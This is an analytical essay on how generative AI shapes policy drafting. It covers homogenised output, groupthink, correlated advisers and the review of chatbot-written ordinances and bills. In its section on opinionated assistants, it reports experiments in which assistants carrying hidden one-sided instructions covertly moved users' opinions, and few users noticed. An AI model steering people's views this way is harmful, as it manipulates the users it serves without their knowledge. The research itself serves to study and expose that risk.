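People in most of these experiments had little reason to care whether their work resembled anyone else's. Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested the effect of giving them a reason in two preregistered trials, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one, 200 people wrote short stories. In the other, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera from a fixed list of features. In each trial, half the participants could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. The researchers promised half the participants a bonus for technical quality and the other half a bonus if their submissions were among the most original.

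Nearly everyone with access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft of a story, and those drafts were strikingly similar. Many began with the narrator waking up. But few people submitted a draft unchanged, and the edits restored much of the lost variety. This supports the view that measurements of models' raw output overstate how similar people's finished work will be.

Among people writing with the model, those paid for originality produced more varied work than those paid for quality. The difference was clear for the camera pitches. The smaller story trial showed a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. In both trials, even the writers paid for originality produced less varied work than people writing alone. Those paid for originality kept using the model but copied less of its text, and their work scored slightly lower on technical quality.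 People who knew AI tools well relied more heavily on the model's suggestions and produced more similar work.

An official's usual incentives look more like the bonus for quality. A department wants a brief that is clear, accurate and in the right format, and it rarely rewards an official for proposing something no other city has considered. The camera pitches also resemble policy briefs in that everybody had to work from the same facts. But a pitch can be original by describing the same camera in a new way, while describing rent subsidies in a new way doesn't change the policy a brief proposes.

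### Assistants with an opinion

A model could also change what officials think of the options. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text whenever they paused, with hidden instructions that kept its suggestions on one side of the question.

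People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and those who wrote with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in both directions, which is usually considered small.

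Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, and only 30% of those who disagreed did. The posts that people wrote fastest were the most slanted, which is worrying for anyone drafting to a deadline. However, the study didn't randomise writing time, so people who wrote quickly may have cared less about the subject.

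A newer study found the same effect on harder subjects. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, an assistant that favoured standardised testing moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words.

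The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how far each person moved. Scientific American reports in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that opinions moved towards the assistant's side on every topic. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Jakesch and colleagues had avoided subjects on which people have entrenched opinions, so the death penalty result suggests that firm opinions offer only limited protection.

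*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how this happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar one-sided assistant, playing back a recording of each person's writing session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought. The writers began judging whether they agreed with the text on the screen instead of searching their memory for ideas. One had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Writers generally felt in full control because they could delete any suggestion, but they didn't choose which ideas the assistant would show them.

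The logs also showed that people using an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone, and wrote more about the topics it suggested, even in text they composed themselves. Padmakumar and He, by contrast, found that writers' own contributions stayed varied. The assistants in *Reactive Writers* interrupted people with unrequested suggestions that favored one side of an argument, which would encourage both narrowing and imitation. About 31% of the average text came from the assistant, but people finished only about 7.5% sooner because they spent so long reading suggestions.

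Some interviewees also gained ideas. One said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. The assistant widened the discussion for that person, even though it gave the same two topics to many others.

These experiments all used deliberately biased assistants, so they show what a slanted model could do, but not how far an ordinary chatbot would shift the views of an official who asks about rent subsidies.

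### Shifted opinions and converging opinions

A model can shift people's average opinion without making their opinions converge. Suppose three officials rate landlord regulation at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If a model's advice raises every rating by one point, the ratings become 3, 6 and 9, and the officials disagree as much as before. If the advice instead moves each rating halfway towards 6, they become 4, 5.5 and 7, and the gap between the highest and lowest falls from six points to three.

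The uniform shift can still change what officials recommend. If they recommend anything they rate at 6 or higher, the shift raises the number who recommend landlord regulation from one to two. A shared model could therefore move many cities' advice in the same direction without bringing their officials' opinions closer together.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, measured the direction and spread of opinions after conversations with ordinary models. They had 4,088 Americans rate policy proposals on subjects such as tax, voting rules, energy and the regulation of chatbots. Most then discussed the subject with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts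 and discusses the issues in small groups.

The models moved average opinion in broadly the same direction as the deliberative polls had, which Hewitt and colleagues consider a good sign. But the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The rise wasn't clearly different from the one among people who had talked about travel, so the safest reading is that the conversations didn't make opinions converge. Opinions did converge among participants using the Habermas Machine, but they were working towards a statement their whole group could endorse.

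This is better evidence about policy opinions than the experiments with biased assistants, but Hewitt and colleagues divided participants among six models and reported the spread across all participants together. If different models pushed people in slightly different directions, users of the same model could have converged without it showing in the combined results. A department where everyone uses Copilot wouldn't have that variety of models.

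Influence may also depend on the topic. Individual ratings changed by an average of 1.30 points on questions about chatbots and 0.94 points on questions about American politics and energy. People probably had firmer opinions about tax than about how a chatbot should cite its sources. Part of both figures is noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice.

People can also converge by not taking a position. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and offered 55 of them GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who had the model write much of the text than among people without a model. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

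However, participants chose how heavily to use the model, so those who let it do the writing may have been people with no strong opinion. Only 27 people were in the heavy-use group. If the model does make writing more neutral, how much that matters for government depends on the document. Neutrality is appropriate in a summary of the evidence on rent subsidies, but it is a problem when a mayor has asked for a recommendation.

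### Professional judgement and citizens' proposals

Evidence from academic peer review suggests that some professionals are no more careful than paid volunteers. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. The organisers had banned AI-generated reviews, and senior colleagues could see who had written each one, but a detector still classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as machine-generated. Among about 9,000 papers with one human-written and one machine-generated review, the machine-generated reviews gave scores about a point higher. They also put less weight on clarity and importance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at scale.

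Reviewing a paper is fairly similar to appraising a policy option, since both require choosing and applying criteria. The result adds to the concern about officials who let a model shorten their lists of options. Reviewers who broke the conference's rules may have been less careful than their colleagues in other ways, but that wouldn't explain why their reviews shared the same priorities.

A direct test for government would ask officials to advise on the same problem with and without a model, and would count the different options across all the briefs. None of the experiments described here did that. Galasso and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Democracy*, have registered a field experiment that comes fairly close, with citizens instead of officials. It runs on Le Primarie delle Idee, an Italian website where people submit and vote on policy proposals. Between June and September 2026, the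 researchers randomly assigned users to develop a proposal in conversation with an AI assistant or to write one themselves from a template.

One of the main outcomes is how much the proposals within each group differ in topic and meaning. The researchers will also check whether AI-assisted proposals are closer to Italian parties' existing programmes, which would help show whether the assistant steers people towards familiar policies. They had published no results when they updated the registration on 13 October 2026, and didn't yet know how many people had taken part. They estimated they would need about 460 people in each group to detect a modest difference between proposals. Users could ignore their assignment, and many may never have submitted anything, so the assistant could change the range of proposals by changing who finishes one.

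## Whether agreement through a shared model repeats the failures of groupthink

AlgorithmWatch warned that a minister may mistake one model's answer for agreement among several officials. Governments have regretted trusting agreement among advisers before, and a common explanation is groupthink. A shared model produces agreement differently, so the usual remedies for groupthink may not work on it.

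### Janis's theory

In *Groupthink*, Janis blamed several American policy disasters on the desire to agree within close-knit groups. His main example was the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961 President Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land a small brigade of Cuban exiles in Cuba. The plan falsely assumed, among other things, that the United States could hide its role and that obsolete bombers could destroy Fidel Castro's air force in a surprise attack.

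Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, set out strong objections in a memorandum but raised only "a few timid questions" in meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told Schlesinger that the president had decided and that he should not push the matter any further. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, didn't tell the group that three officials outside it also objected. At the most important meeting, the president asked every member except Schlesinger to vote.

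Janis eventually named seven conditions that make groupthink likely, which Esser (1998) reviews in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. The group is cohesive and cut off from outsiders, and its members have similar ideologies. Its leader promotes a favourite option, and it has no methodical way of making decisions. Its members are under stress from an outside threat and have low self-esteem.

Groupthink has eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group, as Rusk did.

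Groupthink leads to poor decision-making. The group discusses only a few options, often just two. It doesn't reconsider its favourite when risks emerge, and it spends little time on whether rejected options could be made to work. It seeks little expert advice, prefers facts that support its choice and makes no plans for setbacks. Officials who all start from one model's list of options could also discuss too few, without showing any of groupthink's eight symptoms.

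### How the theory has fared

Esser found hundreds of publications that cited the theory of groupthink but only tens that tested it. Many of the tests re-examined the historical cases Janis had used to build the theory, and researchers who already know that an invasion failed may find symptoms too easily. Two analyses of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran disagreed about whether groupthink was involved. When the psychologist Bertram Raven objected that President Nixon's circle during Watergate wasn't close-knit, Janis replied that the real decision-making group had five members, not twelve.

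Laboratory experiments gave little support to the idea that cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition, causes groupthink. In several of the 11 experiments Esser reviewed, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. There was better evidence that leaders contribute to groupthink. Groups whose leaders pushed a preferred solution generally mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, although one study found that they considered more alternatives.

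Esser thought it was too early to say whether the theory was valid. More than a decade later, Rose (2011) found in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables. There is some support for a narrower claim, since a study of 19 international crises that Janis co-wrote found that American decisions with more of the procedural defects had worse outcomes for the United States.

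The finding about leaders may be the most relevant one for policy drafting. If a group proposes fewer solutions when its leader states a preference early, a well-organised list from a chatbot might have the same effect. This is an inference, and the effect may be weaker with a chatbot, which has no authority over anyone's career and which officials may find easier to contradict.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

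Official inquiries often use "groupthink" more loosely than Janis did. In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) describes it as people in a group tending to think about the same things in the same way. Many witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, blamed it for the country's poor preparation. Jenny Harries, who led the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures, rejected that explanation.

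Hallett found that the British government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland shared three mistakes. They believed that the country was well prepared, they believed that preparing for pandemic influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and they failed to consider in advance how well measures such as lockdowns would work. Public Health England, the agency responsible for protecting the public from infectious disease, had planned for only a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection.

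The report attributes these failures at least partly to groupthink, but its explanation doesn't require anyone to have been silenced. Hallett writes that either nobody had thought about these issues, or nobody could get enough other people to think about them and act. Only the second resembles the Bay of Pigs. If nobody had thought about the issues, encouraging people to speak up wouldn't have helped.

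Between emergencies, the devolved administrations also relied on the same scientific advice as the government in London. A gap in that advice could leave the same gap in all four governments' plans, even if nobody was pressured to agree. A shared language model could create the same problem, but these governments had it years before ChatGPT, which is another reason not to assume that officials without a model would have thought independently.

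### Pressure and shared information

Suppose five housing officials recommend rent subsidies, and none of them mentions regulating landlords. The mayor hears the same advice whether the cause is groupthink or a shared model, but the officials reached it differently:

| | Groupthink | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | Some officials prefer regulation or doubt subsidies | All have read much the same list |
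| During the meeting | Loyalty and pressure keep the doubts out of the discussion | They have little to disagree about |
| Who is affected | Members of one close group | Anyone who uses the model, including people who never meet |
| What private interviews would find | Often, hidden doubts | The same recommendation |

Private interviews wouldn't always expose groupthink. Janis thought members usually come to believe in the group's choice and so suppress their doubts unintentionally. A later analysis found that the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam involved people who agreed in public but not in private, while four other cases fit Janis's description.

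The two problems can also reinforce each other. An official who has spent an afternoon with tenants may suspect that subsidies won't help people whose landlords refuse to do repairs. If four colleagues arrive with nearly identical briefs because they used the same model, the official may decide the suspicion must be wrong and keep quiet, so social pressure keeps the model's position from being challenged.

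### What agreement is worth as evidence

The classic argument for trusting a group's judgement is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If three such voters are officials who are each right 70% of the time, for example about whether rent subsidies reduce evictions, their majority will be right 78% of the time. For fourteen officials, with ties settled by coin toss, the figure is about 94%.

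The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still fail to be independent, because seeing the same evidence or learning the same concepts can lead them to the same mistakes. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors and many expert panels violate the independence assumption for this reason. If the shared evidence is misleading, adding more jurors won't correct the error. The same applies to officials in ten cities who read one model's summary of the housing research.

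A short formula gives the size of the loss. Let σ² be the variance of one adviser's judgement. The average of *n* independent judgements has variance σ²/*n*, but if every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The effective number of independent advisers is the number whose average would have that same variance:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, as *Odds Law* (2026) shows:

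| Correlation | Ten advisers | A hundred advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Correlation reduces the benefit of voting too. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) derives the chance that a majority of three is right when each member is right with probability *p*, under one standard model of correlated votes:

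M(ρ) = p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ)

For the three officials who are each right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 78% with no correlation to 71% with a correlation of 0.5, and to 70% if they always give the same answer. The study applied the formula to trading signals from language models. The signals had a correlation of 0.96, so three were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time instead of the 64.9% expected from independent signals.

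A mayor who didn't know that officials' answers were correlated would be much too confident in their agreement. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely beforehand, and ten officials then agree on one. If they are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that they are all right is 99.98%, by a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). If all ten are repeating the answer of a model that is right 70% of the time, the chance is still 70%.

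The city may still get better decisions with the model. If the model is right 80% of the time, three officials who copy it will do slightly better than three independent officials who are each right 70% of the time and take a vote. But officials who copy the model never disagree, so the mayor loses a warning that a question is hard. The independent officials would all agree only 37% of the time.

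Some disagreement is normal even on an excellent panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will take each side in 61% of cases, though the majority will almost always be right. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) therefore suggests that people overseeing groups of AI agents treat unanimity on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. Easy questions also produce unanimity, so unanimity is a reason to check how the advisers reached their answers, not to reject them.

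*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence for a proposal than a divided vote when judgements are more strongly correlated for bad proposals than for good ones. If a model made a flawed subsidy scheme look attractive to every official, while good schemes usually drew a few objections, the mayor should have less confidence in a scheme approved ten to nil than in one approved eight to two.

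All of this applies to questions that have a right answer, such as whether subsidies reduce evictions. Whether the city should fund subsidies instead of shelters depends partly on values. The formula also doesn't account for options that nobody considers. Ten officials could judge subsidies independently and still never consider landlord regulation, just like the ten drafters who copied one list.

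### How correlated models are

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated models' errors were when they judged which of two answers was better. They made ten judges from five fairly small open models, each with two styles of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of one set of comparisons. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, their accuracy was much lower and their errors were just as strongly correlated.

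Hossain and colleagues also tested whether preference tuning causes the correlation. They trained three of the open models on preference data using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was brief and used only about 200 pairs of answers, so preference tuning could still have an effect in commercial models, but the result is a reason not to blame it for all of the agreement between them.

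None of these figures measures the correlation between the judgments of officials, who edit a model's output and have information it lacks. Officials also share reports and training, so their judgments were already correlated before they shared a model. If a shared model raised that correlation from 0.2 to 0.5, ten officials would go from being worth 3.6 independent advisers to 1.8. These numbers are invented, but the comparison is fairer than one that assumes the officials were fully independent to begin with.

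### Which of Janis's remedies carry over

Janis drew nine remedies largely from two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy handled with much the same advisers as the Bay of Pigs. Several bring out hidden doubts. For example, the leader asks every member to act as a critic, or holds a "second-chance" meeting where people voice remaining doubts before the group commits. These remedies would have helped Schlesinger, but they will do less for officials who sincerely believe that the model's list is complete.

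Other remedies collect separate judgements. An organisation can give the same question to several groups under different leaders, or split one group in two and compare the results. These remedies fail if every group consults the same model, so a department would need at least one group to list its options without it.

Janis's advice that leaders shouldn't state a preference at the start has the best experimental support, and it is easy to adapt to language models. Officials could write down their own options before they look at the model's list, so that the list is less likely to limit the discussion.

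Outside experts may be the most useful remedy, provided they know something the model doesn't. A lawyer who represents tenants might point out that the city already has powers over landlords that it never uses. Non-experts can help too. Hallett describes a 2016 simulation of an influenza pandemic in which officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country. Hunt refused, and the government developed new protocols for such decisions. Hallett recommends wider use of red teams, groups of outsiders who challenge a plan, but a red team that drafts its challenges with the department's chatbot would lose some of its independence.

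### Assigned and authentic dissent

Janis also recommended appointing a member as devil's advocate to argue against the majority at each meeting. A chatbot can do this at any hour, and no employee has to risk their career by objecting. But the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that assigned objections don't work as well as sincere ones. She describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

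In one experiment, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Participants favoured a low sum. They saw scripted comments that seemed to come from the other members, and in some groups one member argued for a high sum. Participants learned either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. People who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for their original view.

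The other experiment is closer to policy drafting because it counted solutions. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. They listed more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. A devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everybody knew the advocate believed the position. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role, because they can't change that person's mind.

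Nemeth's account gives no sample sizes, and other research is more favorable to assigned critics. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that debated a plan against a counter-plan. The study compared two kinds of assigned dissent, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth's finding about sincere dissent.

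A model told to object has an extreme form of the weakness Nemeth identified, because the official knows that the model is following an instruction and would argue the opposite if asked. Nemeth's results therefore suggest that its objections may not prompt officials to think of more options, and could even leave them surer of their first choice. However, Sasahara and colleagues cite research in which one dissenting AI adviser on a panel made people conform less, although wider disagreement confused them. Conforming less could make an official more willing to raise an option, though it wouldn't necessarily help them think of more.

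An objection can also be useful because it brings new information. Nemeth held the arguments constant to isolate the effect of sincerity, so the experiments don't show what happens when a critic does this. A model that left landlord regulation off its first list might well include it in its answer when an official asks what is wrong with subsidies. The official then has another option to consider, even if the objection persuades nobody. However, the model's objections still leave out ideas that nobody has written down, as its lists do.

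Authentic dissent has to come from somebody who holds a different view, and fewer officials may hold one if they all started from the same list. A model could still help an official who suspects that regulation would work but can't yet say why. The official could ask the model for evidence, check it, and then argue the case at the meeting out of conviction.

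## Whether government review restores the missing options

After an official writes the brief on homelessness, a manager edits it, lawyers turn the chosen option into an ordinance, residents comment on the draft, and the council votes. If a chatbot's list of options left out landlord regulation, any of these people could add it.

Whether government review restores the missing options depends partly on what reviewers are looking for. They can find an error by reading the draft, but to notice a missing option they have to know about it already or search for it elsewhere. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) makes a similar distinction about legal work. A lawyer can read one case and confirm that a rule is consistent with it, but would find it much harder to confirm that the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent.

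Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use a model where checking the output takes about as much effort as doing the work. By that standard, officials shouldn't rely on a model for a complete list of options, because checking that nothing is missing means repeating the search. An official who only wants a few extra ideas doesn't need to check that the list is complete.

### How much review it would take

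Reviewers don't have to be very good at spotting missing options to make a difference across many cities. Suppose again that ten cities copy one model's list, which omits landlord regulation with probability 0.6. Four people review the brief in each city, and each has the same independent chance of adding the option if it is missing:

| Each reviewer's chance of adding the option | Probability that one city's brief still omits it | Probability that all ten briefs omit it |
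|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.009 |

If each reviewer has a 10% chance of thinking of landlord regulation, many individual briefs still omit it, but the risk that all ten do is almost as low as it was for ten independent officials without a model. If the chance is 1%, review helps little. These figures assume that the reviewers think independently, which they won't if they all consult the chatbot that wrote the list.

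### Kingsland's data centre ordinance

In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot transcripts behind their laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent his entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh's Transformer article, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), shows in unusual detail how Spell used ChatGPT to make law for about 20,000 people.

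In late 2025 Spell heard that a data centre might be built in Kingsland, which had no building standards for data centres. He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and gave them to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance 3–0. Before the vote, one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it.

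A manager without a chatbot might well have adapted DeKalb's proposal by hand. Small governments have long copied laws from elsewhere, and Spell often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer. He largely settled the approach before the model wrote anything, by deciding to regulate data centres and choosing DeKalb's proposal as the starting point. His prompt didn't ask for alternatives such as a temporary ban. The case therefore doesn't show that a preference-tuned model narrowed Kingsland's options.

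ChatGPT contributed most of the text. According to Transformer, it wrote and edited the preamble, the water and noise standards, the rules for testing generators and more. Some of these clauses may reword DeKalb's rules, while others may be the model's own. Telling them apart would take a clause-by-clause comparison of the two documents. Because rewording makes copying harder to trace, the software that found the 10,000 copied bills could easily have missed an ordinance like this one.

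Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes problems that the council's review missed. The ordinance restricted data centres larger than 100,000 square feet to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. The city also held no public hearing, although Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions. Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed a hearing.

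The missing hearing matters more for policy options than the missing zone, because residents could have used a hearing to suggest something the draft left out. Outsiders intervened only after the vote. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group. The commander of a nearby naval submarine base urged the city to delay the rezoning, and the businessman withdrew the request in May.

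Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the council later rescinded the ordinance. Outside scrutiny worked in Kingsland, but it came late and removed a rule without replacing it with a different option.

### What human review meant in Kingsland

Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it meets his needs and doesn't require editing. That makes the review hard to assess from the documents, because an unedited draft looks the same whether somebody studied it or skimmed it.

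The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), citing the Transformer report, describes some ChatGPT sessions that lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. ChatGPT wrote a policy on the rights of pregnant workers in about 15 seconds. It wrote an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed.

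The length of a ChatGPT session is a poor measure of review, since Spell could have read the drafts after closing it. Both policies also implement federal laws, so the city may have had little reason to make them original. But nobody told the council that a chatbot had written the texts, so members who didn't know had no particular reason to wonder what it might have left out.

In another case, ChatGPT expanded the scope of Spell's work on rules about backflow, which is when contaminated water flows back into the public supply. It offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution on fees, then to write a guide for staff. Raw Story reports that Spell replied "yes" each time and that the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge, and didn't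 recognise another fee.

The superintendent's comments suggest that one knowledgeable reader could have caught mistakes that the council missed. That reader would also have been well placed to judge whether Kingsland had a better way to prevent backflow. Review by someone who knows the subject can do both if it happens before the vote.

Kingsland may not be typical. Spell handed over far more than any other official Hsieh contacted, has unusually broad duties, and used a free account, which limits access to OpenAI's best models. But Mila Gascó-Hernández, a professor who studies local governments' use of AI, told Transformer that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

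### Two larger cities

Review was more careful in Everett and Bellingham, two larger cities in Washington state. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) draws on thousands of pages of chat logs, mostly from these cities. Their mayors said staff review all AI-generated content for bias and inaccuracy.

The logs show that staff caught invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and a reference to a state law that doesn't exist. In Everett, ChatGPT repeatedly misstated the share of each racial group that struggled with housing costs, until a staff member objected. The council later approved updates to the comprehensive plan that guides the city's development, and those updates included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output. The published documents don't appear to contain factual errors. Mayor Cassie Franklin wasn't worried because "so many people"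 oversee the plan.

This is good evidence that ordinary review can remove false statements, but all of those mistakes were in text that the reviewers could see. Two other exchanges in Everett are more relevant to missing options. In one, a staff member uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked a chatbot what policy questions the city should consider. The staff member was trying to find gaps, but the chatbot could have overlooked the same things as one asked for a list of options.

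In the other exchange, ChatGPT summarised 29 public comments on the comprehensive plan as showing "significant concerns" about rapid development. The staff member, who had looked through the comments, replied that they generally supported more housing and higher density. Without that correction, officials might have dropped options that residents wanted. The staff member could check the summary because a person can read 29 comments in an afternoon.

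### The lawyers who draft bills for the House

The US House of Representatives has much stronger review than Kingsland. Its Office of Legislative Counsel employs lawyers who turn members' ideas into bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation into drafts that congressional staff and outside groups had written with Claude or ChatGPT. A person who has advised the office on the technology said its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would spend writing them from scratch.

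That comparison is one person's estimate, though Politico based its account of the office's difficulties on interviews with eight current and former officials. Charles (2026), in *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation*, quotes Politico on the mistakes, which include wrongly cited statutes and incorrect legal definitions. These can delay a bill or lead to lawsuits once it passes.

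Correcting drafting errors improves a bill without adding policy options. A lawyer who fixes the definition of "tenant" in a bill on rent subsidies has no reason to ask why the legislator didn't propose regulating landlords. The law also requires the lawyer's office to stay impartial on policy, so pressing alternatives on legislators would violate that duty.

The lawyers check whether a bill does what its sponsor wants. Joe Morelle, a Democratic member, warned that AI could produce "language that does not accurately reflect a member's policy intent". If a member wanted to regulate landlords and a chatbot drafted a subsidy scheme, the lawyers would probably notice. This protects members when a model drafts a different policy from the one they chose, but it can't help a member who got the idea from a model's list.

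The extra work could also make other ideas less likely to come up. A lawyer who writes a bill from scratch has to ask the member's staff what they want to achieve, and that conversation may reveal another way to do it. A finished draft makes it easier to skip the conversation, and the lawyers have little time to spare. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress and had 78 lawyers in 2025. At that staffing level, each lawyer would have prepared almost four bills a week, in addition to amendments. More than half of the lawyers have less than ten years' service.

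Other reviewers in Congress are similarly strict about accuracy. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service tested AI on bill summaries to help clear a backlog, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards. But a summary only has to describe an existing bill, so even a perfect one wouldn't mention what the bill's sponsor failed to consider.

Automated review can also affect a proposal before any lawyer sees it. House Republicans have a tool called the Byrd Bot, which tests ideas against a Senate rule limiting what budget bills can contain. Charles describes it as a way to avoid losing provisions at the last minute. The tool suggests wording changes that may save some ideas, but staff might also abandon an idea that a parliamentary official would have allowed.

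### Federal rules and the duty to consider alternatives

American courts sometimes look for missing options. In 1981 the federal road safety regulator scrapped a rule that would have required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers planned to install mostly belts that people could detach, and the regulator doubted that these would save many lives. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the regulator, partly because it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

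The court said that an agency needn't consider every conceivable alternative. Airbags were already part of the rule that the regulator was scrapping. An agency would face much less legal risk if it omitted an option that no existing rule or public comment had mentioned. Courts therefore help most when somebody outside the agency has already raised the option.

A court can overturn a rule if the agency didn't respond to significant comments, so the obligation to respond is much stronger than an obligation to listen to residents at a hearing. It gives agencies a practical reason to find out what their drafts left out, although they can answer a suggestion by explaining why it is a bad one.

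Agencies are quickly bringing AI into this process. Ascher recounts that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. In 2026 the Department of Transportation was reportedly planning to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. The Treasury disclosed a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents.

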